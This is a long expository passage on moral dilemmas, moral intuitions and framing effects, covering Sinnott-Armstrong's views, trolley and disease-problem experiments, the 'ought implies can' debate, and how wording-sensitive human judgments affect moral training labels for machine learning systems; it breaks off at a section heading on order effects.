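# Moral dilemmas, framing effects and the use of human moral judgments as training labels

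## What moral dilemmas, moral intuitions and framing effects are

A moral dilemma is, roughly, a situation in which a person has moral reasons to take each of two or more actions but cannot take them all. A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from how someone presents a case, such as its wording or its place in a series, when nothing morally relevant about the case has changed. Philosophers have done most of the work on dilemmas, and psychologists most of the work on framing. Both subjects bear on how far anyone should trust people's answers to hard moral questions. This now matters to engineers too, because they use such answers to train and score machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

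The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has worked on moral dilemmas, moral intuitions and framing effects. He earned his doctorate at Yale in 1982, taught for many years at Dartmouth College and moved in 2010 to Duke, where he holds a chair in practical ethics and a further appointment in psychology and neuroscience, according to his Duke University profile, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*. In his book *Moral Dilemmas* (1988), he defended the possibility of moral conflicts in which neither side overrides the other. From 2006 on, he argued that framing effects, among other things, give people reason to distrust their moral intuitions until they have some independent support for them, most directly in the chapter *Framing Moral Intuitions* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008). He did most of his later work on AI with others. Duke University lists conference papers of his on general frameworks for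 moral decisions by machines (2017), on fitting human values into the algorithm that matches living kidney donors with patients (2018), and on whether people's moral preferences are stable enough for a machine to learn (2024 and 2026). He takes part in several of the disputes described below and has helped produce some of the data on them.

### Three uses of "moral dilemma"

In ordinary speech, people call any hard moral problem a moral dilemma. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral Dilemmas*, says that several introductory ethics anthologies have that title simply because their topics are difficult, and that many people use the phrase even when it is unclear whether morality is involved.

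Moral philosophers usually define a genuine moral dilemma much more narrowly, as a situation in which moral requirements conflict, the agent cannot meet them all, and none overrides the others. Someone who has made two equally serious promises and can keep only one may be in that position. A problem does not qualify just because it is very hard, since it may still have a right answer that nobody has found yet.

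Psychologists mostly use "moral dilemma" to mean a sacrificial dilemma, an invented case in which some people can survive only if someone sacrifices others. The best-known examples began in philosophy. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) discussed Philippa Foot's case of a trolley whose brakes fail with five workmen on the track ahead. The driver can steer onto a side track where one workman stands. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. She asked why the bystander may turn the trolley, killing one to save five, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

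Two versions of the story have since become standard material for experiments:

- In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Footbridge, the trolley is again about to kill five people. The bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him off. The man will die, and his body will stop the trolley.

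People answer these two cases differently nearly everywhere that researchers have looked. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to visitors to a website called Moral Machine and analyzed the responses of 70,000 people in ten languages. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch and 51% chose it in Footbridge. In a third case, Loop, the bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where the body of one worker stops it before it can reach the five, and 72% chose the sacrifice. The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries. The sample was far from representative (the researchers estimate that a third of it consisted of young, college-educated men), so the order is more reliable than the exact percentages.

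Awad and colleagues point to two differences that make Switch easier to accept. The single death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge it is the means of saving them. Footbridge also requires the bystander to use personal force against the victim. Philosophers disagree about whether either difference matters morally.

A sacrificial dilemma need not be a genuine moral dilemma. Thomson reported that everybody she had asked about Foot's driver agreed he may turn the trolley, and some thought he must. If those who said "must" are right, one consideration overrides the other and the case has an answer, however horrible the scene. If people in an experiment split evenly or waver over Footbridge, that is no evidence that the case lacks an answer, since they may just find the answer hard to see.

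### Moral intuitions and moral intuitionism

Many readers of Footbridge have a verdict before they have any argument for it. Such a verdict is a moral intuition, a moral belief that a person holds without having inferred it from other beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong's definition, quoted in Hermann (2017), *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, adds that such beliefs are "immediate, confident, and stable".

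Psychologists and philosophers use the word "intuition" in different ways, and the differences matter for reading the experiments. Psychologists usually mean a fast response made without reflection. Some philosophers, including Robert Audi, allow that an intuition may come after long reflection, as long as the person did not infer it. Others, such as Michael Huemer, hold that an intuition is a "seeming", a state in which something strikes a person as true, rather than a belief. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the idea with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to someone who knows that it isn't. Similarly, someone who comes to believe that only consequences matter may stop believing that it is wrong to harvest a healthy man's organs without his consent, but it may still seem wrong to them.

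Experimenters record people's answers, which might express how a case seems to them, a considered belief or something else. For this reason McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), including Sinnott-Armstrong, write about moral judgments and avoid the word "intuitions" in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a pooled analysis of earlier experiments. That seems sensible, but it lets defenders of intuition reply that the experiments didn't test intuitions.

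Holding a belief without inferring it is different from being justified in holding it. A belief has non-inferential justification if its justification does not depend on whether the believer can infer it from other beliefs. Hermann's example is the belief that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong. It seems that a person who holds this belief runs out of reasons to give at some point, but hardly anyone would call the belief unjustified for that reason.

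This can be understood in a weak or a strong way, and Sinnott-Armstrong thinks only the strong one helps his opponents. On the weak reading, the believer need not have made an inference, but must be committed to one that would support the belief. On the strong reading, the belief is justified even if the believer has no such inference available. The strong reading is needed because of an old regress problem. If every belief needs support from another belief, then that other belief needs support too, and so on without end. A supporting argument that the believer hasn't gone through doesn't stop the regress, because its premises need support as well.

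Moral intuitionism is the view that some people have non-inferential justification, in the strong sense, for believing some moral claims. More careful intuitionists do not claim that intuitions are certain or infallible.

On Bedke's account, W. D. Ross is the most influential intuitionist in contemporary debates. Ross thought it self-evident that having made a promise counts in favor of keeping it. He wrote in 1930 that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", and compared them with the sense perceptions on which natural science relies. Sinnott-Armstrong's challenge is that these convictions change when they should not.

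### Framing effects and the disease problem

A framing effect is a change in people's moral verdicts caused by the wording of a story or its position in a questionnaire, neither of which seems relevant to what the bystander may do. The same is true of the speaker's accent. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives the uncontroversial example that someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley should still think so after hearing the same story in a Scottish accent. The gap between 81% in Switch and 51% in Footbridge is not a framing effect, because different things happen in the two stories.

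Two kinds of framing effect come up often in the research. Valence framing means describing the same outcome either positively (lives saved) or negatively (lives lost). An order effect is a change in judgment that depends on which case people see first.

The classic example of valence framing is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman presented in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The paper reports students' answers to short classroom questionnaires at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and that it had two programs to choose from. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B, while another group of 155 read the same introduction but chose between programs C and D.

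| Program | How the questionnaire put it | What happens to the 600 | Share who favored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die | 28% |
| C | 400 people die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die | 78% |

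The third column has only two different entries. Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so A and C are the same program. A one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, so B and D are also the same. The gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the sure option, so the only choice is whether to gamble. Anyone who favors A should therefore favor C. Yet 72% favored the sure option when it was worded as 200 people saved, and 22% favored it when it was worded as 400 people dying.

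The result seems to extend beyond students. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and McDonald and colleagues note that later researchers have often replicated it.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, though the observed percentages do not depend on the theory being right. On this account, people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than final outcomes, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Suppose v(x) is the value a person puts on a gain or loss of x lives, with v(0) = 0. Describing outcomes in terms of people saved suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead, so 200 survivors are a gain. Because the value of gains flattens out, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and the sure thing looks better than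 the gamble. Describing outcomes in terms of people dying suggests a starting point at which everyone is alive. Losses flatten out too, so losing 400 lives feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, and the gamble looks better. According to the theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which strengthens the preference for the sure thing in the first version and for the gamble in the second.

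A and C may not mean quite the same thing. The sentence about saving 200 people doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader who took it to mean "at least 200" would have a good reason to prefer A to C. Answers that differ between paired wordings like these are inconsistent if the wordings convey the same information, and McDonald and colleagues acknowledge an ongoing debate about whether they do.

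A more awkward problem for a study of moral judgment is that the students were asked "Which of the two programs would you favor?" They were not asked which program it would be morally right to adopt, or whether adopting the other would be wrong. Someone can easily favor A and still think that a health minister who chose B would have done nothing wrong. The disease problem is therefore evidence that wording can reverse people's preferences in a matter of life and death, but drawing a conclusion about moral judgments requires experiments that ask a moral question. The experiment also had a between-group design, in which different people see the different versions. Because no student answered both, the results do not show any student giving contradictory answers or identify which individuals would have switched.

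### Labels and ground truth

To train a machine learning system to judge moral cases, a developer typically starts with a set of examples and asks people to judge them. Each person's answer, attached to its example, is a label. The developer trains the system to reproduce the labels, then scores it on further examples by how often its output matches their labels. Labels that the developer treats as correct are called ground truth.

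Awad and colleagues collected the trolley answers to compare countries, but they also made the dataset public, so a developer could use it for training labels. Visitors to the website saw two pictures side by side, one for each possible decision, with the question "What should the man in blue do?" Suppose the developer labels each case with the more popular decision, going by the country averages. Switch and Footbridge would both get the label "sacrifice", with 81% support in Switch and 51% in Footbridge. A system that declined to push the man in Footbridge would then be marked wrong, although on those averages almost half of the people gave the same answer.

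Wording can affect the labels in the same way. If the developer had used the majority answer from Tversky and Kahneman's first group to label the disease problem, the sure program would have been recorded as correct. The second group's majority answer would have made the gamble correct, even though the disease and the 600 people were the same.

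## Whether a person can face a genuine moral dilemma

Anyone who gives a moral case a single correct label assumes that it has a single correct answer. If genuine moral dilemmas exist, some cases have no single correct answer. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule such cases out. Philosophers began to challenge that assumption only in the last sixty years or so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Dilemmas*. Sinnott-Armstrong is one of the challengers. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a dilemma.

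### From a hard choice to a genuine dilemma

Sinnott-Armstrong's 2005 encyclopedia entry, also called *Moral Dilemmas*, starts with conflicts between reasons and narrows them down. Two reasons conflict when the agent cannot act on both. Someone who could get a job by lying to the employer has a self-interested reason to lie and a moral reason not to. Moral philosophers don't normally call that a moral dilemma, because only one of the reasons is moral.

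In an example from Plato, a man borrows a weapon from a friend who later goes out of his mind and asks for it back. The man has a moral reason to return what he borrowed and a moral reason to prevent the harm his friend might do. This moral conflict has an answer because preventing serious harm overrides the debt in this case, so he ought to keep the weapon for now.

A conflict can also lack an answer without being a dilemma. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, Carol can help only one of two equally needy people. Neither reason overrides the other, yet she would do nothing wrong by declining to help either person, as long as she helps enough other people at other times. Her reasons are moral reasons but not moral requirements. A moral reason is a requirement if it would be wrong not to act on it without an adequate justification or excuse. Promises usually create requirements, so someone who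 can keep only one of two promises usually faces two conflicting requirements.

Putting this together, an agent is in a genuine moral dilemma when all of the following are true:

1. She has a moral requirement to do A.
2. She has a moral requirement to do B.
3. She can do either, but she cannot do both.
4. Neither requirement overrides the other.

Some philosophers prefer to define a dilemma as a situation in which every option is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong finds this unclear because "wrong" can be understood in two ways. If an act is wrong whenever it violates a requirement that nothing overrides, this definition is equivalent to defining a dilemma as a conflict between requirements neither of which overrides the other. If an act is wrong only when it violates a requirement that overrides the competing ones, dilemmas are impossible by definition, since two requirements cannot each override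 the other. He infers that people who believe in dilemmas must mean "wrong" in the first, weaker sense.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a more difficult case than Plato's. A student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to join the Free French to avenge him and fight evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He could be fairly sure of helping her by staying, whereas his contribution to the war might come to nothing. It is much less obvious here than in Plato's case that one obligation overrides the other.

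Ranking moral rules so that the higher one always wins does not reliably settle such cases. Ross pointed out that preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is mild and the promise is very important. A ranking also can't resolve a conflict that comes from a single rule. The best-known example is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses to choose, both will die. The same rule requires her to save her son and to save her daughter.

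### The case for genuine dilemmas

A genuine dilemma needs a real requirement on each side, not just two things that Sophie or the student cannot both do. Sinnott-Armstrong tests for a requirement by asking whether it would be wrong not to choose one option if there were no moral reasons for the other. If there were no war, it would presumably be wrong for the student to abandon his mother.

An opponent can accept the result of this test and still say that the requirement disappears once a stronger one competes with it. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this confuses overriding a requirement with cancelling it. If the friend in Plato's story says "keep it, it's yours", he cancels the requirement to return the weapon. If the borrower keeps the weapon to prevent a crime, a stronger requirement overrides the first, which still has some force, as a physical force does when a larger one opposes it. The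 borrower may still owe his friend an explanation, and he should return the weapon when it is safe.

This remainder is called moral residue, the remorse, apology or compensation that is still appropriate after either choice in a conflict. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus are the best-known philosophers to have used it to argue for dilemmas. Sophie will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so Sophie does wrong whichever choice she makes.

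The Stanford entry sets out two good replies from opponents. One is that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, because saying that Sophie should feel guilt already assumes that she did something wrong. Some painful feeling is certainly appropriate, but it could be regret, which does not involve believing that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anesthetic will intensely regret the pain without thinking that she acted wrongly.

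The other reply is that even guilt and apologies can be appropriate without wrongdoing. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee, even though breaking the promise was right. The entry also describes a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. The driver is not at fault, but most people would find it strange if he calmly observed that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

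Residue therefore seems weak as a proof of dilemmas, because it also follows conflicts that have an answer. It better supports the narrower claim for which Sinnott-Armstrong uses it in his entry, that there is a requirement on each side. He relies on other considerations to show that neither requirement overrides the other.

Symmetry is the most persuasive of these. Nothing in Sophie's situation makes the requirement to save her son stronger than the requirement to save her daughter, and it makes no sense to say that a rule overrides itself. Sartre's case is not symmetrical, so a believer in dilemmas has to say that the requirements are incomparable, meaning that neither is stronger and they are not exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, the student's problem would go away if his mother became slightly more dependent on him, which is hard to believe.

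Incomparability is easier to doubt than symmetry, because it is hard to tell apart from ignorance. Perhaps the student only lacks information, and ought to fight if he knew he would make a difference to the war and stay if he knew he wouldn't. Everyone in this debate agrees that people sometimes can't tell which requirement prevails, and that this doesn't show that neither does. So challenging an opponent to say what the student should do proves little, because the opponent can admit to not knowing.

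### Two ways to derive a contradiction

Some opponents think they don't need to discuss cases, because the idea of a dilemma leads to a contradiction. Here, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) means "the agent can do A". The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "if ... then", and □ means that something holds necessarily, given how the world works. In Sophie's case, A could be saving her son and B saving her daughter.

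O(A) and O(B) do not contradict each other, even if she cannot do both. Neither do O(A) and O(¬A), because the contradictory of "she ought to do A" is "it is not the case that she ought to do A", not "she ought not to do A". To get a contradiction, an opponent of dilemmas has to add principles about obligation.

The closure derivation adds two principles. The first, closure, is that if an agent ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily involves doing another, she ought to do the other too. The second, deontic consistency, is that nobody both ought to do something and ought not to do it.

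| Line | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | Description of the dilemma |
| 2 | O(B) | Description of the dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A and B) | Description of the dilemma |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | Line 3: doing B rules out doing A |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) → (O(B) → O(¬A)) | Closure |
| 6 | O(¬A) | Lines 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | O(A) → ¬O(¬A) | Deontic consistency |
| 8 | ¬O(¬A) | Lines 1 and 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The agglomeration derivation starts from the same three lines but adds two different principles. The first, agglomeration, is that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second, "ought implies can", is that someone who ought to do something is able to do it.

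| Line | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | O(A), O(B), ¬C(A and B) | Description of the dilemma |
| 4 | (O(A) and O(B)) → O(A and B) | Agglomeration |
| 5 | O(A and B) | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | O(A and B) → C(A and B) | "Ought implies can" |
| 7 | ¬O(A and B) | Lines 3 and 6 |

Here lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

Both derivations are valid, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject at least one principle from each table. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman reject dilemmas instead, because they take the principles to be true in virtue of the concepts involved. Among believers, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can", while Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration. Believers commonly answer the closure derivation by rejecting closure.

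Philosophers have written much more about agglomeration and "ought implies can" than about the closure derivation, but the Stanford entry argues convincingly that the closure derivation is harder to escape. Deontic consistency follows from two principles that look almost trivial. One is that whatever a person ought to do is permissible, and the other is that an act is permissible exactly when there is no obligation not to do it. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of obligation without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

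Sinnott-Armstrong (1987), in *Moral Dilemmas and 'Ought and Ought Not'*, called a version of the closure derivation "probably the strongest argument" against dilemmas. He responded by examining what people convey in conversation. When one speaker says that Sophie ought to save her son and another says that she ought not to, they seem to disagree. They do disagree if each claims to know the overriding reason. But if "ought" refers only to a reason that nothing overrides, both can be right, and they seem to disagree because of what hearers normally take such remarks to suggest.

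In the same paper he considered a further problem. Suppose someone accepts that Sophie ought to save her son and also ought not to. By agglomeration, she then has a single obligation to both save him and not save him. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by closure she ought to do anything at all. One could avoid this by restricting agglomeration to acts that are possible together, or by limiting closure in a similar way. Sinnott-Armstrong regarded these repairs as ad hoc unless there was an independent reason for them.

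The same standard applies to the rest of the debate. If the only reason to reject a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, neither side has given the other a reason to change its view. The Stanford entry credits Sinnott-Armstrong with going further than any other believer in dilemmas to find independent reasons for rejecting such principles. The best-known principle he argues against is "ought implies can".

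### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Peter Vranas gives the example of a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. but spent the previous evening at the movies instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student has no paper and cannot produce one in time. If "ought" implies "can", the student can correctly tell the professor that the obligation no longer exists, which seems much too easy a way to escape it. Vranas defends the principle despite this example, and Sinnott-Armstrong used similar ones in a 1984 paper, *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'*. These examples are independent of the debate about dilemmas because the student faces only one obligation.

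The paper's title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that a remark can suggest something that is not part of its meaning, because hearers assume that the speaker is trying to be helpful. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but a speaker can add "in fact, they all have" without contradiction. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, "ought" suggests "can" in the same way. Advising people to do what they cannot do is usually pointless, so advice suggests that they can do it. A professor who says at 8:57 that the student ought to hand in a paper by nine is obviously not giving advice, so the remark does not suggest that the student can. If this is right, line 6 of the agglomeration derivation is false, although it sounds true in most conversations.

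Thirty years later, Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues at Duke tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) illustrate the reasoning with the word "bachelor". If most competent speakers said that Pat is a bachelor and not male, that would be strong evidence that "bachelor" does not mean what we thought. Similarly, if "can" is part of the meaning of "ought", people who know that someone cannot do something should deny that the person ought to do it.

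*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiments. In the first, every participant read two stories in random order. In both, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, thirty minutes' drive away. In one story, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to arrive by noon. Participants then rated how far they agreed that, as of 11:45, Adams still ought to keep the noon appointment. Most participants (68%) disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when Adams had stayed home on purpose.

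A follow-up experiment with 195 participants used only a blameless breakdown. People's "ought" ratings went up and down with their ratings of blame, but not with their ratings of what Adams could do. In a third experiment, participants said that the agent ought to do the impossible only when he was to blame for being unable to do something he was morally obligated to do.

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, got stronger results from eight online experiments with about 40 Americans per condition. In one story, Walter has promised to pick up Brown at the airport, but a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to do so. Participants chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able", and 80% chose "obligated, but not able". In another story, 95% said that a man paralyzed since birth ought to save a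 drowning girl. The figure was also 95% when no human could have swum fast enough to reach her. Hardly anyone blamed these agents. When a four-way question asked about blame instead of obligation, 97% said that Walter was unable and not blameworthy.

In another of their stories, which presents a moral conflict, a lifeguard named Jessica sees two swimmers drowning too far apart for her to rescue both, and she saves one. Of 41 participants, 93% said that she had a duty to rescue both and was physically unable to do so. The average rating for whether she deserved blame was 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. If their answers are taken at face value, most participants accepted line 5 of the agglomeration derivation and rejected "ought implies can".

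The two research teams' findings are in obvious tension, although the teams presented them as agreeing. Most people in the Duke experiment said that Adams no longer ought to keep his promise after a blameless breakdown, while most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Walter was still obligated after a blameless accident. The Duke question, unlike the other one, named a time and contained the word "still".

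Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that "obligated, but not able" was just a good summary of the airport story, in which Walter acquires an obligation at the beginning and later becomes unable to meet it. They gave the same story to 123 people and varied only the wording of the answers.

| Wording of the answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Walter is obligated to pick up Brown, but is not physically able to | 88% |
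| Walter is not physically able to pick up Brown, but is obligated to | 47.5% |
| Walter is obligated to pick up Brown, even if he is not physically able to | 5% |

In a second study, they used the original wording and then asked participants what their answers had meant. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and agreed that Walter was literally unable, 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident. In a third study, with clearer questions, 126 of 127 people chose the answer that fits "ought implies can".

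The words "even if" and "because" in the answers are unlikely to have produced the reversal. Kurthy and colleagues checked this with a story about a playground safety worker who is suddenly paralyzed before he can remove some broken glass. When the answers included the connecting words, 88% of participants said that he was not obligated under the circumstances. When the answers left out the clause about inability, 84% still said so.

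None of this addresses the case that matters most to Sinnott-Armstrong, in which people make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. In *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Cohen describes a follow-up by Michael Hannon that does. Hannon repeated the question about Adams staying at home, and 70% agreed that at 11:45 he ought to meet Brown at noon. When Hannon asked those people to choose a fuller description of their view, 58% chose the one saying that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier, which is compatible with "ought implies can". So at most about three in ten of all the participants can have meant that Adams was obligated to do something that had become impossible.

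Interviews support the same conclusion. In *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) reports that his former doctoral student Kyle Thompson repeated an experiment of this kind and also asked participants to think aloud and explain their answers. The ratings again seemed to show people rejecting the principle, but in the transcripts almost 90% kept to it, for example by explaining that the man ought to try to arrive on time, or that he should have left earlier.

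Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi report some evidence on the other side in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*. They gave 1,070 people a story about a train passenger who stays seated when someone on crutches boards. In one version, the passenger is asleep. People asked whether the sleeper ought to give up the seat tended to agree, but those asked whether the sleeper *can* give it up also tended to agree, so this is hardly a case of "ought" without "can". The more interesting result is a framing effect, in which people agreed more strongly that the sleeper ought to stand when the story used "you" than when it used "Alex". The researchers concluded that such judgments are too unreliable to refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", though they still thought the principle had lost its claim to be intuitive.

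The "empirical refutation" of "ought implies can" looks premature, because most people who seem to reject the principle turn out, when asked, to have meant something else. This does not prove the principle. It could be false even if most people accept it, or it could be a conceptual truth that many people fail to notice, as Vranas and Zimmerman have both allowed. Some philosophers defend it on other grounds, for example that deliberating about doing the impossible makes no sense. Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019) reply to one such defender, Bart Streumer, in *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*.

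A more recent proposal could explain why both sides find their examples convincing. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that the meaning of "ought" depends on the conversation, much as the meaning of "tall" changes when people are discussing basketball players. "Ought" implies "can" when people are deliberating or giving advice, but not when they are describing an ideal. When they are assigning blame, "ought" implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for the inability, which is close to the pattern that Chituc and colleagues found. Bradley concludes that philosophers cannot in general rely on the principle in their arguments.

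If Bradley is right, the agglomeration derivation fails for the "ought" that describes an ideal. It could be true that Sophie ought to save both her children, in the sense that this would be the ideal outcome, even though she cannot do it. But few opponents of dilemmas would object to that. They deny that she has conflicting obligations about what to do now, and the principle holds for that kind of "ought".

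### What opponents say about Sophie

Opponents still have to explain what Sophie ought to do. Zimmerman answers that she has a single disjunctive requirement, to save one child or the other. O(A or B) replaces O(A) and O(B), and she can meet it. The Stanford entry points out that a disjunctive requirement is natural in other cases. If someone can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves. The low blame ratings for Jessica the lifeguard fit this view well.

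Believers in dilemmas can answer that rescuing a stranger is too different from condemning one's own child for the comparison to hold. Some of them distinguish situations where more than one act is obligatory from situations where every available act is forbidden, and they put Sophie's choice in the second group. Telling someone to "do one or the other" is more natural when both acts are good than when both are terrible.

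In his entry, Sinnott-Armstrong also considers the objection that if neither requirement overrides the other, Sophie may choose either child and so is not in a dilemma. He answers that whether she may do so depends on what "may" means. If only an overriding requirement can make an act impermissible, both choices are permissible, and her situation still meets his definition. If any requirement that is not overridden can make an act impermissible, neither choice is permissible. The disagreement then looks smaller, because both sides can agree that Sophie should save one child and that neither choice is better. They disagree about whether she also violates a requirement to save the child who dies.

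Another objection is that one of the main purposes of a moral theory is to guide action, and a theory that allows dilemmas recommends incompatible actions. This has some force, but in Sophie's case the disjunctive requirement gives her no more help in choosing between her children than a theory with dilemmas does. It does imply that she can choose without doing wrong, which may matter a great deal to her.

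Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, makes that the center of his case. He is attracted to the principles in the two derivations but thinks they cannot settle the issue, because believers in dilemmas can reasonably reject some of them. His own argument began as a gut reaction that saying Sophie did wrong whatever she chose treats a victim as a wrongdoer, by holding her to standards nobody could meet. He compares this to a god who arranges the world so that people cannot keep all his commandments and then condemns them for breaking some.

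Sayre-McCord turns this reaction into an argument by constructing a "fairer counterpart" to any theory that allows dilemmas. Wherever the original theory implies that an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, though she cannot do both, the counterpart implies only that she ought to do A or B. The rest of the theory can stay the same, so it can still include many incomparable values and still imply that Sophie would be wrong to decide by tossing a coin. He thinks that demanding the impossible is a moral defect on any plausible theory. He concludes that the counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards, and that we should believe it instead unless it has some offsetting disadvantage.

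Sayre-McCord's favorite objection to his own argument is that a theory can describe a better morality without describing morality more accurately. Suppose some friends spend a day working out what their country's laws are, and then spend the evening designing fairer ones. The evening's work teaches them nothing new about what the laws are. Sayre-McCord replies that morality is different from law. If the friends had spent the day working out the principles of morality and then found fairer ones in the evening, they would have reason to doubt that their first set was right.

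Not everyone will accept that. In *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (Duke Chronicle, 2016), one of the Duke researchers said that many people think it unfair to say that someone ought to do the impossible, and added, "I think that's the way morality is." Sayre-McCord concedes that his argument fails against a theory whose most basic principles entail incompatible obligations, because the exception clause would remove the theory's core.

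Sayre-McCord and Sinnott-Armstrong may also be arguing about different things. Sayre-McCord is attacking the view that Sophie deserves blame or guilt whichever child she saves, but Sinnott-Armstrong's definition does not commit him to that view. He defines a moral requirement as a reason that it would be wrong not to act on unless one had an adequate justification or excuse, and Sophie has as good an excuse as anyone could have. She could therefore be in a genuine dilemma, in his sense, and be blameless. Sayre-McCord acknowledges that the less one reads into the word "wrong", the less it matters whether there are dilemmas at all.

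## Experiments that change the wording or order of a moral question

People who believe in genuine moral dilemmas don't think every moral question is one. The other questions presumably have better and worse answers, and Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that people's intuitions are a poor guide to those answers without independent support. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change something about a question that should not affect the answer, and see whether people's answers change.

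Most of these experiments use a between-group design, in which researchers randomly assign each person to one of two versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. This design measures only the net change in answers, though. If ten people in a hundred would switch from yes to no and another ten from no to yes, the percentages would be the same for both versions.

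### Saving five or killing one

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people to imagine being the bystander in Switch. Participants rated two options, throwing the switch and doing nothing, from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Half saw a "kill" version, in which the options mentioned only who would die (one person if they threw the switch, five if they did nothing). The other half saw a "save" version, which mentioned only who would be saved. On average, participants mildly agreed with throwing the switch in the "save" version (+0.65) and mildly disagreed in the "kill" version (−0.78).

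In one way this is better evidence than the disease problem. Both groups had already read that throwing the switch would save five people and kill one, so neither lacked information. But the question was "What do you do?", which, like the question in the disease problem, is not a moral question. Demaree-Cotton leaves both experiments out of her survey of framing studies for this reason. Petrinovich and O'Neill wrote that their wording and order effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

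People's choices also depend on how fully the options describe the consequences. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes experiments by Kusev and colleagues in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person when the text described all the consequences. One group had more information than the other, so this isn't strictly a framing effect, but it is a reason to distrust any comparison in which the two versions leave out different things.

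In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) came closer to testing a moral question. He gave the disease problem to 98 people in Britain and got nearly the original result. The sure program was chosen by 66% when it was described as saving 200 people, and by 19.6% when it was described as letting 400 die. He then asked whether the fate of the other 400 counted against that program. 74% agreed when the question described them as "not being saved", and 92% agreed when it described them as "dying". Answers to three similar questions, about what counted for the sure program and what counted for or against the gamble, did not differ reliably between the two wordings.

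### Which case comes first

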